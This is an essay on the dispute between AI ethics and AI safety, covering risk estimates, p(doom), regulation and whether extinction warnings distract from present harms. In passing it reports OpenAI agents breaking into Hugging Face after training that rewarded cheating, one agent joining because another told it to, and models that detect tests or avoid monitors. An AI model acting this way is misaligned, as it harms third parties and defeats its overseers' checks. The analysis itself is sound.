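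Some invented numbers show how a risk factor works. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an extremely dangerous pandemic this century, and a 2% chance that people would then fail to contain it. The chance of an uncontained pandemic is 0.2%. If AI adds to misinformation and this raises the chance of failure to 4%, the overall risk doubles to 0.4%, even though AI had no part in making the virus.

The real numbers are unknown, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their account as a hypothesis and deliberately don't weigh it against AI's benefits, such as detecting cyberattacks. Several of the links are also disputed, including the effect of social media feeds on their users. The paper came out a few months before ChatGPT, so the "current" AI it discusses is mostly recommendation and surveillance systems. Its argument supports work on those systems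 more directly than work to stop chatbots from inventing citations.

### What the two camps share

Bristow and colleagues add a psychological reason for resisting the division into "Ethics" and "Alignment". Research on political conflict suggests that once people sort themselves into opposed groups, they hear less from "surprising validators", members of their own side who agree with the other side about something. Examples would be a critic of AI hype who admits that a recent advance is real, or a safety researcher who tells colleagues to stop quoting their p(doom). Bristow and colleagues also find that both camps worry about design flaws becoming harder to remove as more people depend on a technology.

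Proponents of pursuing both together also say that progress for one camp is probably progress for the other, but this doesn't follow from the camps' shared aims and policies. Two people can both support compulsory audits, one to find out whether a system rejects qualified job applicants and the other to find out whether it can help someone make a pathogen. These audits might need different experts and tests.

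Published research is also more varied than the public quarrel suggests. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and grouped them by eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as corrupted images that a program misclassifies. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including mathematical work on agents that resist correction and a few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that equating safety with preventing extinction drives away researchers with other motives. It may also turn people who doubt extinction forecasts against safety measures in general.

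Their count is weak evidence of what safety researchers care about most. They searched for words such as "robust", which are common in ordinary machine-learning papers. They also left out most unreviewed papers and online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and their search ended in November 2023. They acknowledge these gaps. The review does show that a large body of work on making AI safe can be justified without appealing to the threat of extinction.

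### What "AI safety" should mean

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. This definition, called the Safety Conception, covers bias and privacy as well as bioterrorism and loss of control.

Many researchers would say they agree with this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think researchers often use a narrower one in practice. What they call the Catastrophic Conception limits the field mainly to large disasters caused by future systems, so it leaves out most work on discrimination. The Engineering Conception limits the field to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as listing the ways a system could fail and estimating how likely each one is. This would exclude much of the philosophical work on superintelligence, along with proposals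 to license powerful models.

The choice of definition influences who gets research money and whom governments consult. If a minister asks for advice from "AI safety experts" and officials use the Catastrophic Conception, the meeting may include a specialist in biological weapons but nobody who has audited welfare software. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the broader definition to reduce harm by bringing both kinds of expert into such meetings.

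Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety still leaves out some of the work that supporters of the present-first view want. They accept that some valuable work on AI isn't about preventing harm, including work on legitimate power, justice for people AI has already harmed, and systems that help people flourish. Much of the effort to give more people access to AI would therefore fall outside "AI safety", even in its broadest sense. A broad definition could also be convenient for a company, which could advertise its spending on safety while working only on the cheapest problems. The definition also doesn't settle priorities, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project on its merits, and people disagree about those merits.

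### Does fixing today's systems make later ones safer?

Bristow and colleagues don't test their claim that progress is shared. Kasirzadeh gives one example of a method that moved from work on current problems to work on existential risk. Researchers who wanted to explain automated decisions about people developed models whose reasoning is easier to inspect. Others now try to trace the computations inside large models, partly to detect dangerous behaviour. The example shows that researchers can reuse a method, but not that repairing a system for today's users makes its successor safer.

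OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face partly to training that had rewarded cheating. This is one company's account of its own accident, but if it is right, a developer who stops rewarding shortcuts on ordinary tasks may also get agents that are less likely to break into other people's computers.

The particular repairs differ in how well they are likely to carry over:

- **Calibration.** An agent that reports its doubts accurately gives people a chance to step in, whether it is about to send a refund or change the settings at a water plant. But calibration concerns the chance of success, not whether the goal is acceptable. A well-calibrated agent could correctly report that its break-in has a 90% chance of working.
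- **Following instructions.** Training chatbots on people's judgements made them more useful, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also count it as research on controlling AI. It helps only if the system knows whose instructions to follow. One of OpenAI's agents joined the attack because another agent told it to.
- **Monitoring.** The logs and alarms that reveal a faulty refund agent can also reveal a dangerous one. They work less well against a system that can recognise the monitor and avoid it.
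- **Protecting training data.** Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a test on a system that recommended drug doses, in which adding 8% of faulty data changed the doses by over 75% for half the patients. Keeping such data out protects patients now, and could stop an attacker from planting hidden behaviour in a more powerful model.
- **Incident reporting.** This probably carries over best, because investigators can use the same reporting channels whatever kind of system fails. It can't help after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to investigate.

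Training on people's judgements has a further limit. It works because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written themselves, but once a model knows much more than its supervisors, they may approve answers that are subtly wrong. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a way to study this problem with current models, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and called "sandwiching". Researchers choose a subject in which the model knows more than its supervisor but less than an expert. For example, someone with no medical training might supervise a model that answers medical questions, and a doctor would then check whether the supervision had worked. Researchers hope that methods that pass this test will also work where no human expert exists, but nobody can check that in advance.

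A system that behaves well only when it detects a test is a more serious problem. The hiring audit by Vohra and Ravikiran found no sign of this, but it showed that models can often tell when someone is testing them. If a future model broke its rules only when it thought nobody was checking, developers could fix every fault their tests found and still miss the dangerous one. This is one reason researchers want to inspect what happens inside a model as well as what it does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the same approach could help with discrimination, since some kinds depend on how a program reaches its decision.

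Researchers could test the carry-over claim directly with two copies of the same model. They could train one copy to be honest about its doubts and follow rules in ordinary customer service, and give the other the same amount of training aimed only at finishing tasks. They would then give both copies a difficult job in a different field, with a chance to cheat that didn't look like a test. If the first copy cheated less, that would be much better evidence for the joint view than overlapping lists of concerns.

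### When a better system is a bigger risk

Some of what developers call safety work may mostly make models more capable. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their general ability and found a strong positive correlation for many of the tests. They called their study *Safetywashing* because a company could use such tests to present a more capable model as a safer one.

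The squared penalty used to reward honest confidence shows how this can happen. If a model states its confidence honestly, its average penalty falls from 0.21 to about 0.05 as its accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, even though it has become no more honest about its doubts.

The Princeton team's reliability metrics show that researchers can measure something other than capability. But the metrics don't cover whether an agent has the right goals, which is what worries people most about future systems.

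Reliability can also increase the danger, because people give a more reliable system more freedom. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a month and fails in 1% of them. A person reviews its work and catches 95% of the failures, so an average of 0.5 failures a month get through. The developer then cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, so the company using the agent dismisses the reviewer and gives it 10,000 tasks a month. An average of ten failures a month now get through, 20 times as many as before, even though the agent fails a tenth as often.

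The company also gets ten times as much work done, which may be a good tradeoff for refunds but is a worse one if a single failure could shut down a power station. Businesses would also have less reason for the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor expect of them if a system were reliable on everyday tasks but still dangerous in rare situations. Companies could reduce this risk by continuing to require human approval for irreversible actions, even after the agent's record gives them little reason to expect a mistake.

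### When there isn't enough money or time for both

People on both sides complain that "do both" avoids the hard choice. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in a 2023 Noema essay that we can't make every AI risk a priority, because governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. They accept some shared measures, such as keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. But they think other measures would reduce one risk and worsen another. For example, restricting the release of open models might make it harder for a dangerous system to spread, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

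Bristow and colleagues report the worry that working only on today's harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years could make a similar objection to a programme that gives half its staff to those harms. Bristow and colleagues suggest that institutions give each concern its own team. Separate teams would stop one concern from crowding out the other completely, but somebody would still have to set their budgets.

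*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated systems. The group takes long-term risks seriously but puts accountability for existing systems first. Its work includes methods for assessing a system's effect on basic rights. It has also tested chatbots around elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found that safeguards against misinformation didn't properly protect regional candidates.

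Loi and colleagues agree that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other. They think this stops being possible when one side multiplies a small chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, because the result outweighs any present harm. They call the two perspectives "structurally at odds" as long as such calculations dominate. They also suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats. This idea resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, and they say it would need more research.

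Their objection is strong against people who count all possible future generations. It is weaker against those who fear a catastrophe within the next decade and count only people already alive, although eight billion lives would still weigh heavily against any present harm. A partnership between the camps may therefore need an agreement that some work on present harms will go ahead regardless of the calculation's result.

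Sharing work can still make the choice easier. Suppose a regulator has 20 inspectors to check both ordinary hiring software and the most powerful models, and each programme needs six of them to collect and analyse incident reports. Two separate reporting systems would leave eight inspectors for everything else, while one shared system would leave 14. The regulator would still have to divide those 14, and the two jobs may call for different institutions. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international oversight of advanced AI to prevent a sudden catastrophe, and a network of specialised bodies, like financial regulators, to notice harms building up across different parts of society.

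## How to weigh documented harm against uncertain catastrophe

A regulator with 14 inspectors to divide between hiring software and the most powerful AI models needs a way to compare the two jobs. The inspectors can look for and count people whom faulty hiring software has harmed. An AI catastrophe has no victims yet and may never have any, but it could kill everyone. People who compare such different harms often multiply each harm's size by its probability.

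### Lives saved on average

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. A raffle ticket with a 1% chance of winning £100 has an expected value of £1, although no ticket pays £1.

The same method works for lives. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk of human extinction by one hundredth of its size, in a world of 8 billion people. The number of lives it saves in expectation is

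8 billion × risk of extinction × 1/100

If the risk is 10%, the safety programme lowers it to 9.9% and saves 8 million lives in expectation. If the risk is 0.1%, it saves 80,000. For the same money, the government could repair faulty medical software and save 500,000 people. The safety programme therefore saves 16 times as many people as the repairs at a 10% risk, but only about a sixth as many at 0.1%. Both save the same number at a risk of 0.625%.

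Two officials who agree on every moral question could therefore choose different programmes because they disagree about the probability of extinction. They may not need to know it exactly. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suggests that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%. In the example, the safety programme is the better choice at either probability, saving an expected 1.6 million lives at 2% and 13.6 million at 17%. The difference between 0.1% and 1% matters more to the choice because the break-even point lies between them.

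The average doesn't show how likely each programme is to save anyone. Even at a 10% risk, the safety programme has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction, and otherwise it saves nobody. The repairs save half a million people either way. An official can prefer the surer result without making an arithmetic error, because not everyone accepts the expected-value assumption that a small chance of saving everyone is equal to a certainty of saving the corresponding fraction.

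The choice also depends on how much the safety programme would reduce the risk. If it cut the risk by a thousandth instead of a hundredth, the break-even point would rise to 6.25%. A government deciding whether to fund a programme therefore needs an estimate of that reduction just as much as it needs an estimate of p(doom), the probability of catastrophe that people argue about in public.

### Estimates that differ a hundredfold

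In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about such risks. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The table gives the participants' estimates of the risk that AI causes extinction by 2100, and the expected number of lives the imaginary safety programme would save at each estimate.

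| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | close to 0% (almost none) | 0.38% (304,000) | 1% (800,000) |
| AI experts | 0.25% (200,000) | 3% (2.4 million) | 12% (9.6 million) |

The safety programme is the better choice using the AI experts' median estimate, but the repairs are better using the superforecasters' median. Within each group, the better choice also depends on whether we use the lower or upper quartile.

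Other estimates are no closer together. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) mentions nine forecasters who in 2023 put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. Hanania cites a December 2024 survey on a different outcome, "extinction or extreme disempowerment", in which the middle half of researchers gave answers between 1% and 25%. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes a new project in which AI systems estimated the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

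Some of this spread comes from asking about different events and dates, but the tournament's participants disagreed enormously even on the same question. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, said the numbers vary so widely "because we are clueless". Hinton, who had called 10% "not unreasonable", added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

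### No past cases and no tested model

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to set aside estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works in this case.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters have to use other events, such as the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think these events provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

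Scientists can sometimes calculate a risk from a model. They have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as asteroids get larger, so they can estimate how often a very large one will hit. This works because asteroid impacts depend only on physics. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI companies and governments will behave.

The remaining possibility is to trust people who have forecast other things well. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over, and that one can't tell from a record of everyday forecasts whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. The first reports it accurately, while the second never gives a figure below 1% and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Showing reliably that the first forecaster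 was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One common scoring rule also sets an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster may choose a higher number to avoid that penalty.

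When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor republished their essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they called the newer estimates "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI. They think forecasts of measurable milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs, can be useful because forecasters can learn from the results.

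Their criticism is convincing against anyone who treats 10% as a measurement. A law would be hard to defend to the public on the ground that the risk is 3% and not 0.3%. But the criticism gives no reason to think the true risk is low, since an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high.

### Declining to estimate is also a decision

A government that ignores the estimates still has to decide how much to spend preventing a catastrophe. If it spends nothing, it is acting as if the risk were too small to matter or impossible to reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor make claims about the size of the risk themselves. In a 2024 essay, they argued that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

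Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, similarly notes in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one. Numbers let people compare their views and see how new evidence changes them. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, newspapers gave contradictory predictions, while the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February.

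One successful forecast about a war can't show that anyone is good at forecasting extinction. Hickman's case for numbers is stronger where she uses them to make reasoning visible. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The error somewhat supports her argument, since nobody could have spotted it if she had written "very unlikely" instead of giving numbers.

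Officials can therefore use a rough estimate to find out what their decision depends on. In the example, they would learn that a 0.5% risk and a 1% risk lead to different choices, and that they can't reliably tell the two apart. Knowing this is more useful than false confidence in either programme, but they still wouldn't know which one to fund.

### The asteroid and the nuclear war

Some uncertain risks become much clearer with further research. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a course that would either hit or miss unless someone intervened, so the 2% reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements. Further measurements settled the question.

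In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true size may be zero and more observation or research could show whether it is. They contrast this with nuclear war. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is about events that haven't happened yet, and further study is unlikely to remove it. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, like a possible asteroid strike, because the danger depends on assumptions that researchers can test about how AI systems work and how people will use them.

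The AI Futures Project thinks this distinction is incoherent. Someone with perfect knowledge of the future would also put the chance of nuclear war at either zero or 100%. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, and the middle half of Metaculus estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. The AI Futures Project adds that some of the dangers Narayanan and Kapoor rank higher, such as the erosion of social trust, also lack a precise model, and that nobody knows whether AI will make them worse.

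The boundary is blurred, as the objection shows, but a difference of degree can still be useful. Researchers can probably learn more about how AI agents behave than about what future presidents intend. That is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't justify setting the risk aside in the meantime. Astronomers kept observing the asteroid after the 2% estimate.

Another invented calculation shows how much an answer could be worth. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk of extinction is 10%, and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average risk is 1%, so the safety programme would save 800,000 lives in expectation and the official would choose it over the repairs. If research could first reveal the true risk, the official would have a 10% chance of choosing the safety programme and a 90% chance of choosing the repairs. The expected number of lives saved would rise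 to 1.25 million, a gain of 450,000 from the research.

This works only if the answer comes in time. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) describes a case where it did. In 1942, scientists on the American atomic bomb project asked whether an explosion could set off a nuclear reaction that would burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it. The first test went ahead three years later. AI researchers have no equation that would settle their question, and companies are building the more powerful systems while researchers look for an answer.

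Waiting for certainty can also do harm. The AI Futures Project quotes a column by the economist Tyler Cowen from 3 March 2020 about two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated from its rapid growth in Wuhan. Others doubted the very bad scenarios because most of the world, most of the time, doesn't change quickly, though they couldn't say exactly what was wrong with those scenarios. The second group was soon proved wrong. The critics admit that many other alarms have come to nothing, and one famous success doesn't show how often people should heed alarms, but it does show that a danger can be real before it is proven.

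### A large harm needs only a small probability

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the usual demand for evidence is the wrong way round, because the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told readers to stop discussing an AI doomsday while AI posed risks today.

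Hospitals and courts adjust their standards to how serious a mistake would be. An emergency department treats many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack could be fatal. A criminal court does the reverse and lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is considered worse. Price concludes that someone who wants to dismiss an extinction risk must meet a much higher standard of proof than someone who wants others to take it seriously.

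His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Six months before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned their managers that seals in the rockets could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, the engineers argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, then gave way when NASA officials objected. One official asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The seals failed and all seven astronauts died. NASA's management had been aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

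Price also answers the objection that his rule would forbid almost everything, since someone can always imagine a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Price replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that leading scientists are among those making the claims.

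His argument is weakest here because it relies on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. He could reasonably answer that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that officials often have to rely on expert judgement. But those engineers had designed the part, knew how it might fail and had a simple remedy, which was to wait for warmer weather. AI researchers agree much less about what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

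Price's principle also applies to the remedies. If putting AI under the control of a few companies and governments created even a small chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship, that danger would deserve attention for the same reason. So the principle is a good argument against refusing to discuss catastrophe, but it doesn't help us choose between two policies that each carry a small chance of one. Price wants a single community to work on both present and future dangers, and he doesn't use the principle to rank future ones higher.

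### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI development. They argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By this standard, a government may spend money on defences against AI attacks, but it needs a much better justification to require a licence to develop a model. They say many people opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill because they thought the state was exceeding its authority without adequately explaining why.

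Some supporters of regulation take this concern seriously. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, admits that government action can coerce people who doubt the risks, and that "there is some chance they are right". He wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible".

Price and his opponents may be answering different questions. Taking a risk seriously can mean paying researchers to study it, which restricts nobody, so a low standard of proof seems right. Closing a company's research programme restricts people a great deal and calls for better evidence. Someone can consistently accept Price's rule for funding studies of a risk and Narayanan and Kapoor's rule for prohibitions.

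The harder case is a danger that only a restriction can prevent. People who live near a chemical plant have interests at stake, just as its owner does, and they can reasonably object to a risk they never accepted. As Véliz told The Irish Times, the people who bear most of the risk from AI aren't the ones making the decisions. The AI Futures Project also asks whether laws against biased software would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test, since reasonable people disagree about discrimination too. The principle gives citizens a right to hear reasons for a restriction, but it doesn't require governments to leave a company alone until every reasonable person agrees it is dangerous.

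### Catastrophe without extinction

The November 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid* offers a way to avoid some of these disputes. Its two writers spent years in the environmental debate separating real dangers from predictions of collapse. They argue that people should examine the steps by which AI might cause a disaster and the assumptions behind any number attached to it. They also say that new risks usually resemble old ones more than either side admits.

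The essay applies this test to a RAND study. RAND's researchers ruled out extinction by nuclear war for lack of warheads, but thought AI might be able to wipe out humanity by secretly producing huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The essay asks why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't make more warheads.

They also call misalignment incoherent, because people apply the term both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys by hacking a website. This is mostly a problem with the word, since engineers can treat obeying a criminal and ignoring an instruction as two faults and work on both. The demand for concrete steps is more valuable, because officials can act on them. For example, if an attacker needs to buy DNA, the supplier can check the order. But some disasters surprise everyone, and a government that prepared only for paths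 it could describe in detail would be unprepared for those.

Counting catastrophes short of extinction can raise the estimate of the danger. The Irish Times reports an estimate of 2.1% for the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century, from the same study that gave 0.38% for extinction. If the imaginary safety programme cut both risks by one hundredth, it would save at least 442,000 lives in expectation instead of 304,000. This is a rough calculation from uncertain figures, but the result is close to the 500,000 lives saved by the repairs, even without counting people not yet born.

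### Policies that help under either view

Narayanan and Kapoor think officials can avoid much of the problem by preferring policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions proved wrong. They put resilience at the centre of this approach and divide the measures into four groups in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

| Group | Examples | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
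| Strengthening society | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Whatever happens with AI |
| Building knowledge and capacity | Research on risks, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Even if current views of AI's impact are wrong |
| Warning and defence | Early-warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, AI tools for defenders | Whatever happens with AI |
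| Spreading power | Competition between developers, open models, several regulators instead of one | If AI is a normal technology, but it may make a superintelligence harder to control |

The first three groups have wide support. The AI Futures Project also wants transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation, and its writers call Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". A rule protecting employees who report a dangerous model would also protect those who report a biased hiring program.

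Biosecurity is one area where defences can work even if the argument about superintelligence is never settled. Governments can require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, and can pay trusted experts to look for ways around the checks. These measures would obstruct terrorists whether they used AI or a textbook.

However, a policy that helps under every view may not help much under any of them. Money for local newspapers might strengthen democracy and do almost nothing to stop a group of AI agents from attacking a power grid. These measures also compete with other spending, so governments still have to decide how much each one is worth, which requires some of the estimates they hoped to avoid.

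### Spreading AI or restricting it

The fourth group divides the two sides because some people want nearly the opposite policy, nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Governments might restrict exports of computer chips, require licences for the most powerful models, or ban developers from releasing them for anyone to download. If a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon, a few closely watched developers seem safer than thousands.

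Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such limits would last. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. They also fear that limits would leave everyone relying on a few models with the same weaknesses. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s, partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A single leaked model could also defeat the policy if governments had neglected other defences.

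The AI Futures Project answers that wider distribution can make a crisis harder to manage. After a terrorist attack, for example, a government could tighten financial sanctions more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. Its writers say they don't want to ban open models while leaving the large companies alone. They say a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development could reduce both concentrated power and the risk of misalignment. They also think giving defenders better AI would fail if the defenders' own systems were misaligned.

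How much to fear each policy depends on where the danger comes from. Competition between developers can help protect hospitals and small companies from ordinary criminals by making good defensive tools more affordable. But if the models themselves are dangerous, each additional developer adds another chance for something to go wrong. Both dangers could exist at once, and policymakers would then have to accept more of one risk to reduce the other.

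### What makes an intervention extraordinary

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts much of the normal technology view but thinks it may be wrong about safety. He observes that earlier technologies also produced financial bubbles, lost jobs and a period of dangerous products before regulation caught up, and he thinks American employment and growth look fairly normal so far. But he points out that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses, whereas AI may learn to improve itself.

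Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe Thompson as arguing that AI differs from earlier inventions because it can develop dangerous abilities its makers didn't expect, so governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for AI to spread slowly through the economy, but they disagree with Thompson about the remedy.

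They call a government intervention more extraordinary the more it has of three features:

1. It restricts people because of harm that the government expects but that hasn't happened, especially when a less restrictive remedy exists.
2. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

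An intervention doesn't need all three to count as extraordinary, but each one means it should have a stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as fairly modest, and voluntary tests before release as more modest still. A licensing system that gave officials ongoing power to decide which models anyone could publish would be much more extraordinary. They ask people who favour such powers to say where they would stop.

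Kapoor and Narayanan have historical reasons for concern about restricting technology. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations relaxed those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. These cases show that governments can underestimate a technology's benefits, but not that every restriction fails. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI requires no material that is as hard to obtain.

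The three features fit criminal misuse better than a failure in a company's own laboratory. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after the essay appeared, the company that would face restrictions was also the one running the agents, and the harm, though small, had already happened. If Congress limited such experiments by law after ordinary debate, the law would lack the second and third features, and the first would apply only to the larger disasters the law was meant to prevent. By Kapoor and Narayanan's test, some of the limits that Amodei and others now propose may therefore be less extraordinary than they sound.

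The two sides disagree less about misuse than their labels suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to a powerful model might briefly help by giving defenders time to repair their systems, but they think open models would catch up within a few months. If a water company needs two years to replace its vulnerable equipment, a six-month delay covers a quarter of that time. The delay is of little use unless the company starts replacing equipment before the model's release.

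Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge why governments haven't built more resilience. Legislators must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and schools, hospitals and utilities must act on warnings. The American government isn't good at this, and officials can restrict a handful of companies far more quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan want to improve the normal process of government rather than rely on such restrictions. A fair comparison would judge both policies by how real governments are likely to carry them out, and badly funded resilience could fail as badly as leaky nonproliferation.

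For now, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously spread access to AI while preparing to change course if the evidence changes. Some measures are easier to reverse than others. A government can merge two regulators or stop subsidising hospitals' defensive tools, but it can't recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. It could therefore encourage competition and give defenders early access now, while asking for more evidence before anyone releases the most capable models openly.

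## Whether extinction warnings draw effort away, and whether markets would fix present problems

Protecting a hospital from attack, auditing a hiring program and testing a chatbot in Amharic all take money and the time of people with scarce skills. Many supporters of the present-first view say that warnings of extinction use up both. If this distraction claim is true, people who campaign against extinction risk do harm even when they never oppose work on present problems. Some allies of these campaigners answer that present problems hardly need campaigners, because companies will fix them to keep their customers.

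### What critics say the warnings displace

The best-known versions of the distraction claim appeared in June 2023, just after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race and investors to spend, and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Meredith Whittaker said "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing, said the story "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today".

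Later versions of the argument are more specific about what extinction warnings divert. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a worry about finite talent, funding and attention. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the extinction thesis mainly an "ideological distraction". When the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Lennard found the timing suspicious because people of all parties were beginning to unite against the harms AI was already doing.

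Extinction warnings could affect what the public worries about, what people read, which laws pass, what researchers study or where money goes, and they might affect one of these and not the others. The effect is also hard to see, because work on present harms can grow and still grow less than it would have without the warnings. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 articles on AI and discrimination last year and 120 this year. If it would have run 150 without the extinction warnings, the warnings displaced 30 articles.

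### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how extinction warnings affect public concern. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how serious they would be.

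The table compares people who read extinction headlines with those who read none.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capacity to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
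| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
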